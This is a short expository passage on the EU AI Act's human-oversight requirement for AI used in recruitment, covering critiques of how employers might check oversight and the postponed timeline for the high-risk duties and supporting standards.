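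*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, such as whether overseers know the risks that automation bias poses to applicants and whether they can adjust the AI's rankings. An employer could answer yes to both without knowing how many bad rankings its staff accepted. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the law should require a test of human oversight for each high-risk use.

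The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the high-risk rules, on quality management, so a later standard could still set out how organisations should test their overseers.
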